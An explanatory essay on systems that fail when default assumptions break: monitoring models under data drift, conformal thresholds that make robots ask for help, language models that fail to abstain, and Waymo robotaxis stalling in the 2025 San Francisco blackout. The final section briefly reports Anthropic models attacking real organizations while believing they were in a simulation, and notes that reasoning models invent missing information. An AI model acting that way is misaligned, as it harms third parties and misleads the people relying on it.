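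### Different patients or faulty data?

An alarm alone isn't enough to tell what changed. Leest and colleagues distinguish changes in the population from faults in the data pipeline, the software that collects and prepares a model's inputs. Their main example is a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music streaming subscription. Recorded activity might fall because customers are using the service less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It might also fall because the software failed to match customers with their listening records and entered zeros instead. The inputs would look the same, but the customers would be no more likely to cancel.

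Two common ways to estimate performance without current labels each assume one of these causes. Importance weighting takes old labelled data and gives each example the weight

w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

so that types of input that have become twice as common count twice as much. This works if the population has changed but each input still means the same thing. Optimal transport, as used here, matches each new input with an old labelled one and keeps the old label. That makes sense if a fault has altered the record but not the customer.

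Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and compared the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, with the actual score. The table shows the average errors.

| What changed | Assume performance is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the records lost their activity data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
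| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when its assumption was correct, but worse than doing nothing when the assumption was wrong. When both changes occurred together, neither method did better than assuming that performance had stayed the same.

Counterfactual model testing therefore reproduces changes in the pipeline and in the population separately. Engineers first monitor the pipeline for faults such as unmatched records or outdated data. They introduce the same fault into old data with known labels, adjust those data to resemble the current population, and run the model on the result to estimate its current performance. They then run it again without the fault to estimate how much a repair would help. In experiments with simulated faults in real datasets, separating the two changes generally improved both estimates.

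The method depends on how much of the pipeline engineers can observe, because a fault they don't know about may look like a change in the population. It also uses no current labels, so it can't detect a change in what the same input means unless something else reveals it.

Engineers could have used the method in April 2020 to investigate why the Epic model's alerts had jumped. A sudden jump might also come from a software fault, such as an update that stored temperatures in the wrong unit. Engineers could have checked the pipeline for such faults and reproduced any they found on records from 2019. They could also have reweighted those records to match a hospital without planned operations, a more careful version of the calculation that gave 14%. If the real share of patients with alerts was still well above the result, then known faults and the missing patients did not fully explain the increase.

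But reweighting the 2019 records cannot add COVID-19 cases to them. Patients with a high fever in those records had other diseases, so giving them more weight would have made bacterial sepsis appear more common. The estimate could then have made the model appear to be working as usual when the staff had good reason to doubt it.

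## Systems that stop and ask: a robot with a conformal threshold

Staff at Michigan's hospital had weeks to decide that the sepsis alerts were doing more harm than good, but a robot may have to decide before every action whether to carry on as normal or stop and ask someone. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for making this decision, called KnowNo, with a statistical guarantee about how often the robot will choose the right plan. The guarantee depends on new tasks resembling the ones used to set the robot up, which they may not do in abnormal conditions.

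In one KnowNo example, a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A large language model plans the robot's actions, and without KnowNo the robot would carry out the plan that the model rates as most probable. The second bowl is a reason to doubt that plan. The scene description given to the model includes both bowls but not which one the person means.

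### From an instruction to a question

KnowNo goes through four steps:

1. **Candidate actions.** The language model reads the scene description and the instruction, and writes four possible next actions. The program adds "an option not listed here", shuffles the five options and labels them A to E.
2. **Scores.** The program asks the model which option is correct and records the probability it gives to each letter.
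3. **Prediction set.** The program keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. **Action or question.** If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The method scores letters rather than whole sentences because a language model tends to give long sentences low probabilities whatever they mean. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences, the robot asked for help with every instruction that contained a vague number, such as "a few blocks". When they scored letters, it asked for help with 79% of those instructions.

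The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into sets of answers with a known error rate. It needs a calibration set, here 400 example tasks for which someone has marked the right option. Each task gets a nonconformity score:

κ = 1 − (probability the model gave to the right option)

A high score means that the model considered the right option unlikely. For N calibration tasks and an acceptable error rate ε, the cutoff q̂ is the k-th smallest score, where

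k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 400 tasks and an error rate of 15%, this is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so q̂ is the 341st smallest score. The robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

Suppose the 341st smallest score is 0.8. The robot then keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal one 0.3, the robot keeps both and asks. If the model gives them 0.85 and 0.1, the robot uses the plastic bowl without asking.

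The proof assumes that the 400 calibration scores and the new task's score are exchangeable, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same when we reorder them. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. It falls among the lowest 341 with probability 341/401, or just over 85%, and whenever it does, the right option is in the set.

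This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A worse model leads to larger sets, so the robot asks more questions. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E, but with KnowNo it still reached the 85% target. It needed help with 86% of tasks, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2.

The 85% is an average over all the calibration sets the researchers might have drawn, and about half of those sets would give a robot a true rate slightly below 85%. Ren and colleagues therefore use a stricter cutoff, so that 99% of calibration sets give a true rate of at least 85%. By their formula, this cutoff is about the 357th smallest score.

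Tasks with several steps need another adjustment. If each step were independently right 85% of the time, all three steps of a task would be right only 61% of the time. KnowNo scores a whole task by the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step, so the guarantee covers the complete task.

### How often the robot asked

The table shows results from two physical robots. One did kitchen tasks, and the other sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. The simpler rule adds options, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a set total. Ren and colleagues tuned that total to match KnowNo's rate of correct plans.

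| Robot and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans, but it needed a lot of help. In the kitchen, the robot asked for help on 67 of every 100 tasks to get 25 more plans right. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen might ask less often.

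The kitchen robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because its low-level actions succeeded only about 86% of the time. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and it holds only if the scene description is complete and people answer correctly. If the camera software misses the metal bowl, the language model's input contains no sign of an ambiguity.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone. In the kitchen, it acted without asking on 33% of tasks, and 13% of all its plans were wrong. If all the wrong plans came from tasks where it didn't ask, it was wrong on 39% of those tasks. The actual rate may be much lower, because some failures occur when the robot asks but the right option isn't on its list. Those failures are safer, since the person can stop the robot.

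Selective prediction, in which a system handles a case alone only if its confidence is high enough, measures this risk directly. It uses two quantities:

share handled alone = cases handled alone / all cases

selective error = errors in cases handled alone / cases handled alone

With a stricter confidence threshold, a system handles a smaller share of cases alone. If the confidence score is informative, the stricter threshold also lowers the selective error, which is the error rate on the cases the system handles alone. KnowNo instead limits the error rate over all cases.

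Errors can also cluster in one kind of task. In one test, a person asked the robot to put a soda in "the drawer", although there were two. The robot's set contained only the top drawer, so it didn't ask. The person had meant the top drawer, so this counted as a success, but Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. With this learned default, the robot could fail every time someone means the other drawer and still meet its 85% target overall.

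### Later robots

Several later systems are designed to ask fewer or more useful questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to produce smaller prediction sets, which substantially reduced requests for help.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. Their robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes the results in words. A vision-language model then picks the movement that fits the instruction, or "none of the above". If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to guide its arm and later trains on the correction.

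One of their instructions is to put a block in the hole on the user's "dominant-hand side". If all ten movements use the right-hand hole, the model tends to choose that hole and ignore the possibility that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore ask it to list possible intentions θ first, and then calculate

P(option) = Σ P(option | θ) × P(θ | instruction)

Suppose the model gives a 10% chance that the user is left-handed. None of the movements would suit a left-handed user, so "none of the above" gets about 10% instead of almost nothing. The calibrated threshold determines whether this is enough for the robot to ask.

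With this change, the method reached its 85% target with fewer questions than the alternatives. In a task with a cup, people had to intervene in 6% of steps with this method, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked because several copies of its control network disagreed.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that looks up similar demonstrations before each action. A small added network estimates how far the robot's planned action is from what an expert would do. If the estimate is above a threshold, the robot asks for help. To set the threshold, the researchers run complete tasks with many candidate thresholds, keep those with strong evidence of a low failure rate, and choose the one that leads to the fewest requests.

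In simulation, this raised one model's average success rate from 62.8% to 72.0%, with an expert program supplying the action at 49% of decision points. Asking equally often at random times raised it to 65.5%. But for the CoinRun agent, random requests worked better than requests based on uncertainty. A likely reason is that Liu and colleagues trained their network on expert actions, including cases where misleading demonstrations had led the robot astray, whereas the CoinRun agent's uncertainty came from training in which the coin had never moved.

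Liu and colleagues also add the expert's corrections to the robot's memory. This changes the robot's behavior, so the old threshold is no longer guaranteed to work, and they recalibrate it on new tasks after every update.

### When the calibration set is out of date

Exchangeability can fail for many ordinary reasons. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changed surroundings, different operator behavior, worn hardware and drifting sensors.

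Suppose 360 of the 400 calibration tasks had clear instructions and 40 had ambiguous ones. The robot's set contains the right option for 90% of clear tasks and 40% of ambiguous ones, which gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%. In a new home where half the instructions are ambiguous, the rate falls to 65%. The program would still use the same threshold, and nothing in it would report the drop. (A drop isn't certain. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into formal logic, still did reasonably well on 20 scenarios from a different source, but it had no guarantee there.)

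The new home is a covariate shift, because the mix of instructions has changed but the right response to each has not. Weighted conformal prediction, from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), can restore the guarantee. It gives each calibration score an importance weight w, which is how common that kind of input is in the new home divided by how common it was during calibration. Clear tasks get a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and ambiguous ones 0.5/0.1 = 5. The cutoff is now the score at which the weights, added up from the smallest score, reach 85% of a total that includes the new task's own weight. Ambiguous tasks tend to have higher scores, so the cutoff rises, and the robot keeps more options and asks more often.

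This method requires the weights to be known or estimated from a sample of new inputs. As *KMM-CP* (2026) explains, it also assumes that the new inputs lie within the range of the calibration data. If no calibration task involved a microwave, the method has no microwave tasks to weight more heavily.

Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out, because a few scores receive much of the weight. A common rule of thumb gives the effective number of cases as (Σw)² / Σw², which is 144 instead of 400 in the example.

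Weighting can't correct a concept shift. If the owner of the food-sorting robot stops liking eggs, the scene and the instruction stay the same, so the weights don't change, and the robot may confidently put the egg on the wrong plate.

Adaptive conformal inference can respond to both kinds of shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error rate used to set the threshold after each case:

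ε_(t+1) = ε_t + γ (ε − err_t)

Here ε is the target error rate, ε_t is the rate currently in use, and γ sets the size of each adjustment. If the right option was missing from the set, err_t is 1; otherwise it is 0. With ε = 0.15 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers ε_t by 0.0085, which makes the robot ask more often, and each success raises it by 0.0015.

If ε_t falls below 0, the set includes every option, so there are no misses and ε_t rises. If ε_t goes above 1, the set is empty, so every case is a miss and ε_t falls. Since ε_t can't drift far outside the range 0 to 1, the average error has to approach 15%, however the data change. With these settings, the average error is within 8.6 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 0.9 points after 10,000.

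*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that such methods give up the guarantee at each step in exchange for this long-run average. That matters a lot when conditions change suddenly. After 100 easy tasks without a miss, ε_t has risen from 0.15 to 0.30, so the robot asks for help least often just before the change. The long-run average also doesn't limit the harm from a single early error, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave.

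The method also needs feedback after every case. The robot gets an answer when it asks a question, but when it acts alone, it learns of a mistake only if someone reports it. If it assumes it succeeded whenever nobody reports a mistake, unreported mistakes will raise ε_t and make it ask even less.

### Questions that have no answer

A chatbot can also stop and ask, or say that it doesn't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 20 language models do this when they should. In one example, a user whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give the dog. The default assumption is that a question contains the information needed to answer it, but this one leaves out the dog's weight.

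The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in six categories:

- The answer is unknown.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks necessary information.
- The user's intention is unclear.

It also includes answerable questions, so a model can't do well by declining everything. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines or answers with suitable caution. Another language model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

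Results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better, even when Kirichenko and colleagues compared the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models, a version of DeepSeek R1 and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell even on math and science problems, which this training emphasizes, and the models often invented the missing information. When s1.1 had more room to reason, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

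Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in training discourages abstention. If a model gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess can never score lower than "I don't know". In Tülu 3, a separate series of models, abstention also fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, published later in 2025, cites a second study, by Song, Shi and Zhao, that also found weaker abstention in reasoning models. The paper adds that these models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but don't act on that information, and it proposes a method that improves abstention. These results don't establish how models released in 2026 behave, and the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models.

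Kirichenko and colleagues found that models expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. Counting the reasoning as part of the response raised recall but also produced more false signs of abstention on answerable questions. Yuan and colleagues had a similar problem when their vision-language model reasoned step by step before scoring the options. It overestimated ambiguity, and the robot asked for clarification nearly every time. Reasoning may therefore produce many doubts, with the outcome depending on whether the final step discards them or turns each one into a question.

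A simpler remedy is to tell the model when to abstain. This led both ordinary and reasoning models to abstain more often when they should, without much unnecessary abstention, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

### What a question should cost

If a system can estimate the probability p that its best action is right, and a person's answer would be reliable, it should ask when

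(1 − p) × cost of acting wrongly > cost of asking

Suppose trying the user's patience with a question counts as 1 unit of harm, putting a soda in the wrong drawer as 5, and putting a metal bowl in the microwave as 1,000. The robot should then ask about the soda if its chance of being wrong is above 20%, and about the bowl if that chance is above 0.1%.

KnowNo doesn't make this distinction. It uses one error rate for all tasks, so the wrong drawer and the metal bowl count equally. An operator could set ε low enough for the microwave, but the robot would then ask far too many questions about drawers. Separate thresholds for dangerous actions would be better, although each would need its own calibration tasks. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) includes two robot policies, one that weighs task completion against a penalty for interaction and one based on conformal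 prediction. The first needs realistic penalties and accurate probabilities, whereas conformal prediction works even when the probabilities are inaccurate.

Too many questions can also make the answers worse. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the person always picks the right option, but someone who has approved the same option thirty times may stop reading the list. The person may also be unavailable, especially if many machines run into the same abnormal condition and ask for help at the same time.

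## Robotaxis when the traffic lights went out

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and robotaxis sent requests for human help faster than people could answer them. Fortune (2025) reported that 130,000 homes and businesses lost power. Waymo's driverless cars stopped in front of dark traffic lights or in the middle of intersections, some with their hazard lights blinking.

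The default assumption here was that traffic lights work. Waymo had foreseen that they might fail and designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. The cars could also detect that the lights were out, and they usually acted on that. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement published three days after the outage, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

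But sometimes a car asked a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked well in smaller outages. The checks also depend on the assumption that an agent will soon be free, and the blackout made both assumptions false at once.

### From noon to evening

In January, Waymo (2026) gave a timeline of the day to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the two state agencies that regulate robotaxis. Two weeks later, the city's transportation agency (SFMTA) added its own records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

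| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic signals are already dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo's own facilities have lost power, and it starts returning cars to the depot |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
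| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of stopped cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began almost immediately. Both could be right, because a car can block a street for reasons other than a dark signal.

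It isn't clear why the requests rose so sharply at about 5 p.m. Waymo attributes the rise to the scale of the outage and its system's caution at fully dark intersections. The sun had also just set, which may have contributed because an unlit signal is harder to see on an unlit street.

Each car could detect only that the signal in front of it was dark. The company knew much more, because its own buildings had lost power two hours before the requests piled up. As with the hospital's sepsis model during the pandemic, the organization had information that the software making the decisions lacked.

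Waymo's cars didn't all leave the streets as soon as it suspended service. The company let passengers finish their trips, and cars returning to the depot presumably still had to cross intersections where the signals were out. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo decided to suspend service around the time it became clear that the utility had been too optimistic about when power would be restored.

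### What the 1,593 stops were

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first refused to give the number of stops, calling it a trade secret. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops. The CPUC counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car can't proceed without outside help.

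Some accounts report the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions "more than 1,500 confused robotaxis", and the county transportation authority's summary of the hearing (SFCTA) gives a similar figure. At most 829 cars could have been involved, and some stopped more than once.

In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Someone had to retrieve it in the other 63 or so, which fits the figures Waymo gave KQED of 62 retrievals by its own crews or tow trucks and two by first responders. The city documented at least four cases in which first responders moved a car. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

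The 1,593 stops include cars held up by ordinary congestion or by other drivers, so not all of them were failures at dark signals. Even if they all were, at least 5,400 of the 7,000 crossings would have happened without a two-minute stop. The total also counts a two-minute stop the same as an hour-long one. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

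SFMTA, the city's transportation agency, found 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked city transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA thinks the true number of incidents was considerably higher, because its staff put more urgent work ahead of reporting them. It also acknowledges that the effects of the stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

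### A help desk for unrelated questions

Waymo (2026) reported in February 2026 that about 70 remote agents were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, and that they advise the cars without directly controlling them. One agent for every 43 cars can be enough if the cars need help at unrelated times.

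Suppose each of n = 3,000 cars needs an agent for one minute per hour, so that its chance of needing one at any given moment is p = 1/60. (The rate is invented.) On average, np = 50 agents are busy. If the cars' needs are independent, the number of cars that need help varies around 50 with a standard deviation of

√(np(1 − p)) ≈ 7

The desk has 20 agents to spare, which is nearly three standard deviations. More than 70 cars need help at once only about 0.3% of the time.

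Now suppose that there is a small correlation ρ between the needs of any two cars, because they sometimes run into the same storm or power outage. The standard deviation becomes

√(np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

With ρ = 0.01, the standard deviation is about 39, although the average is still 50. The 20 spare agents cover only half a standard deviation. To restore the original margin, the company would need roughly 160 agents, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

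The formula also shows why a method that worked for a small fleet can fail for a large one. A fleet ten times as large needs only about three times as many spare agents if requests are independent, but eventually almost ten times as many if they are correlated.

The trouble can also start quite suddenly. If 70 agents can each answer one request per minute and the normal load is 50, a blackout that adds 15 requests per minute causes hardly any delay. One that adds 30 brings the total to 80, so the backlog grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach an agent. This could explain why the cars coped for several hours and then didn't. (In practice, the backlog would grow more slowly as it got longer, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests.)

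A question that delays a robotaxi by a few seconds on a normal day can delay it by several minutes in a blackout, so a robotaxi that keeps its normal threshold for asking will ask far too many questions.

The order in which agents answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Telling the second car in a line to go doesn't help until the first has moved. Smith, writing before Waymo had explained what happened, suspected that sorting requests poorly could make delays much worse than the shortage of agents alone would.

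The outage also overloaded Waymo's second help desk, a hotline for first responders. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, most of them unrelated to robotaxis. The hotline had already failed in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times without getting an effective response and the mayor had to text the company.

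### When stopping is the wrong fallback

Waiting for advice is a reasonable fallback for a single car on a quiet street. It mainly delays the passenger and perhaps a few other drivers, who can usually go around. But on December 20, many cars stopped in the same part of the city when ambulances and fire engines most needed the streets.

Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated vehicle should reach when it can't complete a trip. Smith has argued for four years that the industry standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. He also thinks this affects how regulators should classify the cars. A level 4 vehicle has to provide its own fallback, while a level 3 vehicle can rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the better label for a car that just pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't.

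In 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an autonomous vehicle (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*). Uber's developers had not written the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and more remote agents would not have corrected that omission. Waymo, by contrast, had a rule for traffic lights that were out but lost time confirming that it applied.

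In the 2023 Cruise crash, the fallback itself was the problem. After a collision, a robotaxi from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise made its routine maneuver of pulling over and dragged a pedestrian with it. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually shut down, according to a Reuters analysis in Cyprus Mail. Pulling over is normally better than blocking a lane, but it assumes that nobody is under the car. Staying put would have been safer for the Cruise robotaxi, but it was the wrong choice for the Waymo car in front of the ambulance. A fixed rule to stop or to pull over can't be right in both cases, so the car also needs to check its surroundings before it carries out a fallback.

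### What Waymo changed

Waymo made two technical changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond earlier. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there the information they lacked in December. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that cars in such a region don't need to contact a remote agent at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

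This is a better remedy than hiring more agents. Most of the cars' requests during the blackout were about the same thing, so one decision by the company can replace hundreds of separate answers.

But it introduces a new default, that a dark signal inside a marked region needs no human check. In December, police officers had to direct traffic at some intersections, and treating one of those as a four-way stop would be a mistake. A car that asks for help less often has to recognize such cases on its own. Smith also points out that if an outage took down wireless communications, the cars could receive no remote assistance, and presumably no blackout warning either.

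Waymo told the hearing that it had also improved its staffing for major incidents, trained its hotline staff better, and set up a way to prioritize urgent problems. It didn't say how many people it had added. City officials wanted their "avoid the area" messages connected directly to Waymo's software, because a car had blocked firefighters in December even though the city had sent the company two such messages. Waymo's representative wouldn't commit to that at the hearing.

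From July 1, 2026, state law requires operators of autonomous vehicles to have a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. CPUC staff also asked Waymo for its procedures on rider safety during disruptions, and the company supplied them in May, according to a letter from CPUC (2026).

### Fireworks and floodwater

Dozens of Waymo cars stalled again on July 4, 2026, in the traffic jam after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that several ran out of battery and that crews had to tow them away. Waymo said congestion had disrupted its normal operations, according to *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (The Machine Record).

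This fault differed from the one in December, which began with a question the cars couldn't resolve. This time the trouble began with traffic, which also trapped human drivers (one resident for two hours). The default assumption that failed was presumably that a car can reach a charger before its battery runs out. In both events, one cause disabled many cars at once, so the company needed many tow trucks in the same place.

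At least two other cars that weekend drove over lit fireworks, and one caught fire. These cars had the opposite problem, since they kept driving when they should have stopped or gone around.

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into floodwater, which swept it into a creek. Waymo then recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles, and similar incidents occurred in Atlanta a month later (AccuWeather, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026). The cars apparently kept to their default assumption that a road is passable.

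On November 18, the cars in San Francisco mostly seem to have erred in the other direction. At least five stopped on flooded streets during the heaviest rain for that date since 1918, according to the mayor. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that Waymo took half an hour to move one of them into the right-hand lane, with a passenger inside. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling) to drive through water". If the water disabled them, they made the same mistake as the car in San Antonio, but if they stopped because they detected the water, the changes made after the spring floods may have replaced that mistake with the opposite one.

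Either way, the help desk wasn't overloaded this time. Five cars are too few to overwhelm 70 agents, and half an hour of failed attempts suggests that someone was already dealing with that car. As in December, though, the fallback was to stop in a live lane.

Waymo responded faster this time. It had reduced the number of cars on the road as the storm approached, and it suspended service at about 11 a.m. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reported that five days later, with more storms and unusually high tides forecast, the company paused service at 4 a.m., before the flooding. Keeping the cars off the road avoids the problem of how they should behave in floodwater, but it works only for events that someone can predict, so it wouldn't help with a substation fire, which has no forecast as a storm usually does.

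### Fewer crashes, more obstruction

Waymo reports that its cars have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. This is the company's own figure, but other evidence points the same way. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo cars caused no injuries. (That finding doesn't compare them with human drivers.)

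However, a count of crashes leaves out most of what went wrong in the blackout, such as the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that similarly concluded that the cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving but also disrupt emergency services in new ways.

There is also evidence that robotaxis sometimes wrongly follow their defaults at higher speeds. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), three of its cars had entered an active construction zone, and another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles forming a blockade. Waymo says none of this led to a collision or injury.

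Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon computer engineer who has long studied autonomous vehicle safety, accepts that the benefits of robotaxis may outweigh the burdens they place on other people, but he wants those burdens counted. He called the blackout "a shot across the bow" and said an earthquake would have been a real problem. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

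Both think operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. The help-desk calculation supports this, because one event can stop more cars in a larger fleet, even if each car is as reliable as before. Waymo had about 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout and more than 4,000 by late 2026, according to GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site that summarizes a Fast Company investigation.

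## Language models that misjudge the date or take the real world for a test

Unlike a robotaxi, which can detect that a traffic light is out, a language model has no clock or sensors of its own, so it has to infer from text what the date is and whether its actions have real effects. One common default is to assume that the present is close to the end of its training data. Another, which matters when developers test a model on invented tasks, is to assume that everything it encounters is part of the test.

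Both default assumptions have proved wrong in practice. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 dismissed proof of the date as forgery. In 2026, Anthropic models attacked real organizations during what their instructions described as a simulation.

### Why the present seems to be the end of the training data

A language model trains on text written up to a certain date, its training cutoff. Writers mostly use the past tense for earlier years and the future tense for later ones, so a model that learns to predict their words also learns roughly when they were writing. Developers then spend months preparing the model for release, and people may use it for a year or more after that. The default assumption that the present is the time of the training cutoff is therefore out of date almost every time someone uses the model, unlike "Birds fly", which is right for nearly every bird. This is an example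 of concept shift, because the question "What year is it?" stays the same while the correct answer changes.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured this default in two ways. First, they gave models the words "In 1960 there", then the same phrase with other years, and recorded which verb was likely to come next. The year a model implicitly treats as the present is the first year y for which

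P(was or were | y) < P(is, are or will | y)

In 13 base models, which have learned only to predict text, the implied present was on average about 10 months from the true cutoff. In OLMo 2, an open model that trains in two stages on different collections of text, the implied present moved between stages from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller version and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Simple counts of years and verb tenses in the training text moved in the same direction.

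The second method was to ask for the current year directly. Before the smaller OLMo 2 was trained to follow instructions, its answers averaged 2011 and varied by about 15 years depending on the wording. After fine-tuning on example conversations, its answer was 2023 whatever the wording. The years in those examples largely determined the answer. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the examples, the model's answer became 2223.

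A model can't easily correct for the delay by adding a year or two to its cutoff, because it may not know its cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that models may state a cutoff that is too early while inventing events dated long after their training ended. Several models had more than one partial cutoff, perhaps from different stages of training. But even without knowing its exact cutoff, a model could reasonably assume that some time has passed since its training ended.

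### Telling the model the date

Developers can try to correct this by stating the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's messages. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on the smaller OLMo 2 with every year from 1900 to 2250. A version fine-tuned with the date in its prompts named the stated year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verbs matched in only 1.7% and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Among the other models, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters did best on verbs, matching in 53.3% of cases, and it always named the stated year.

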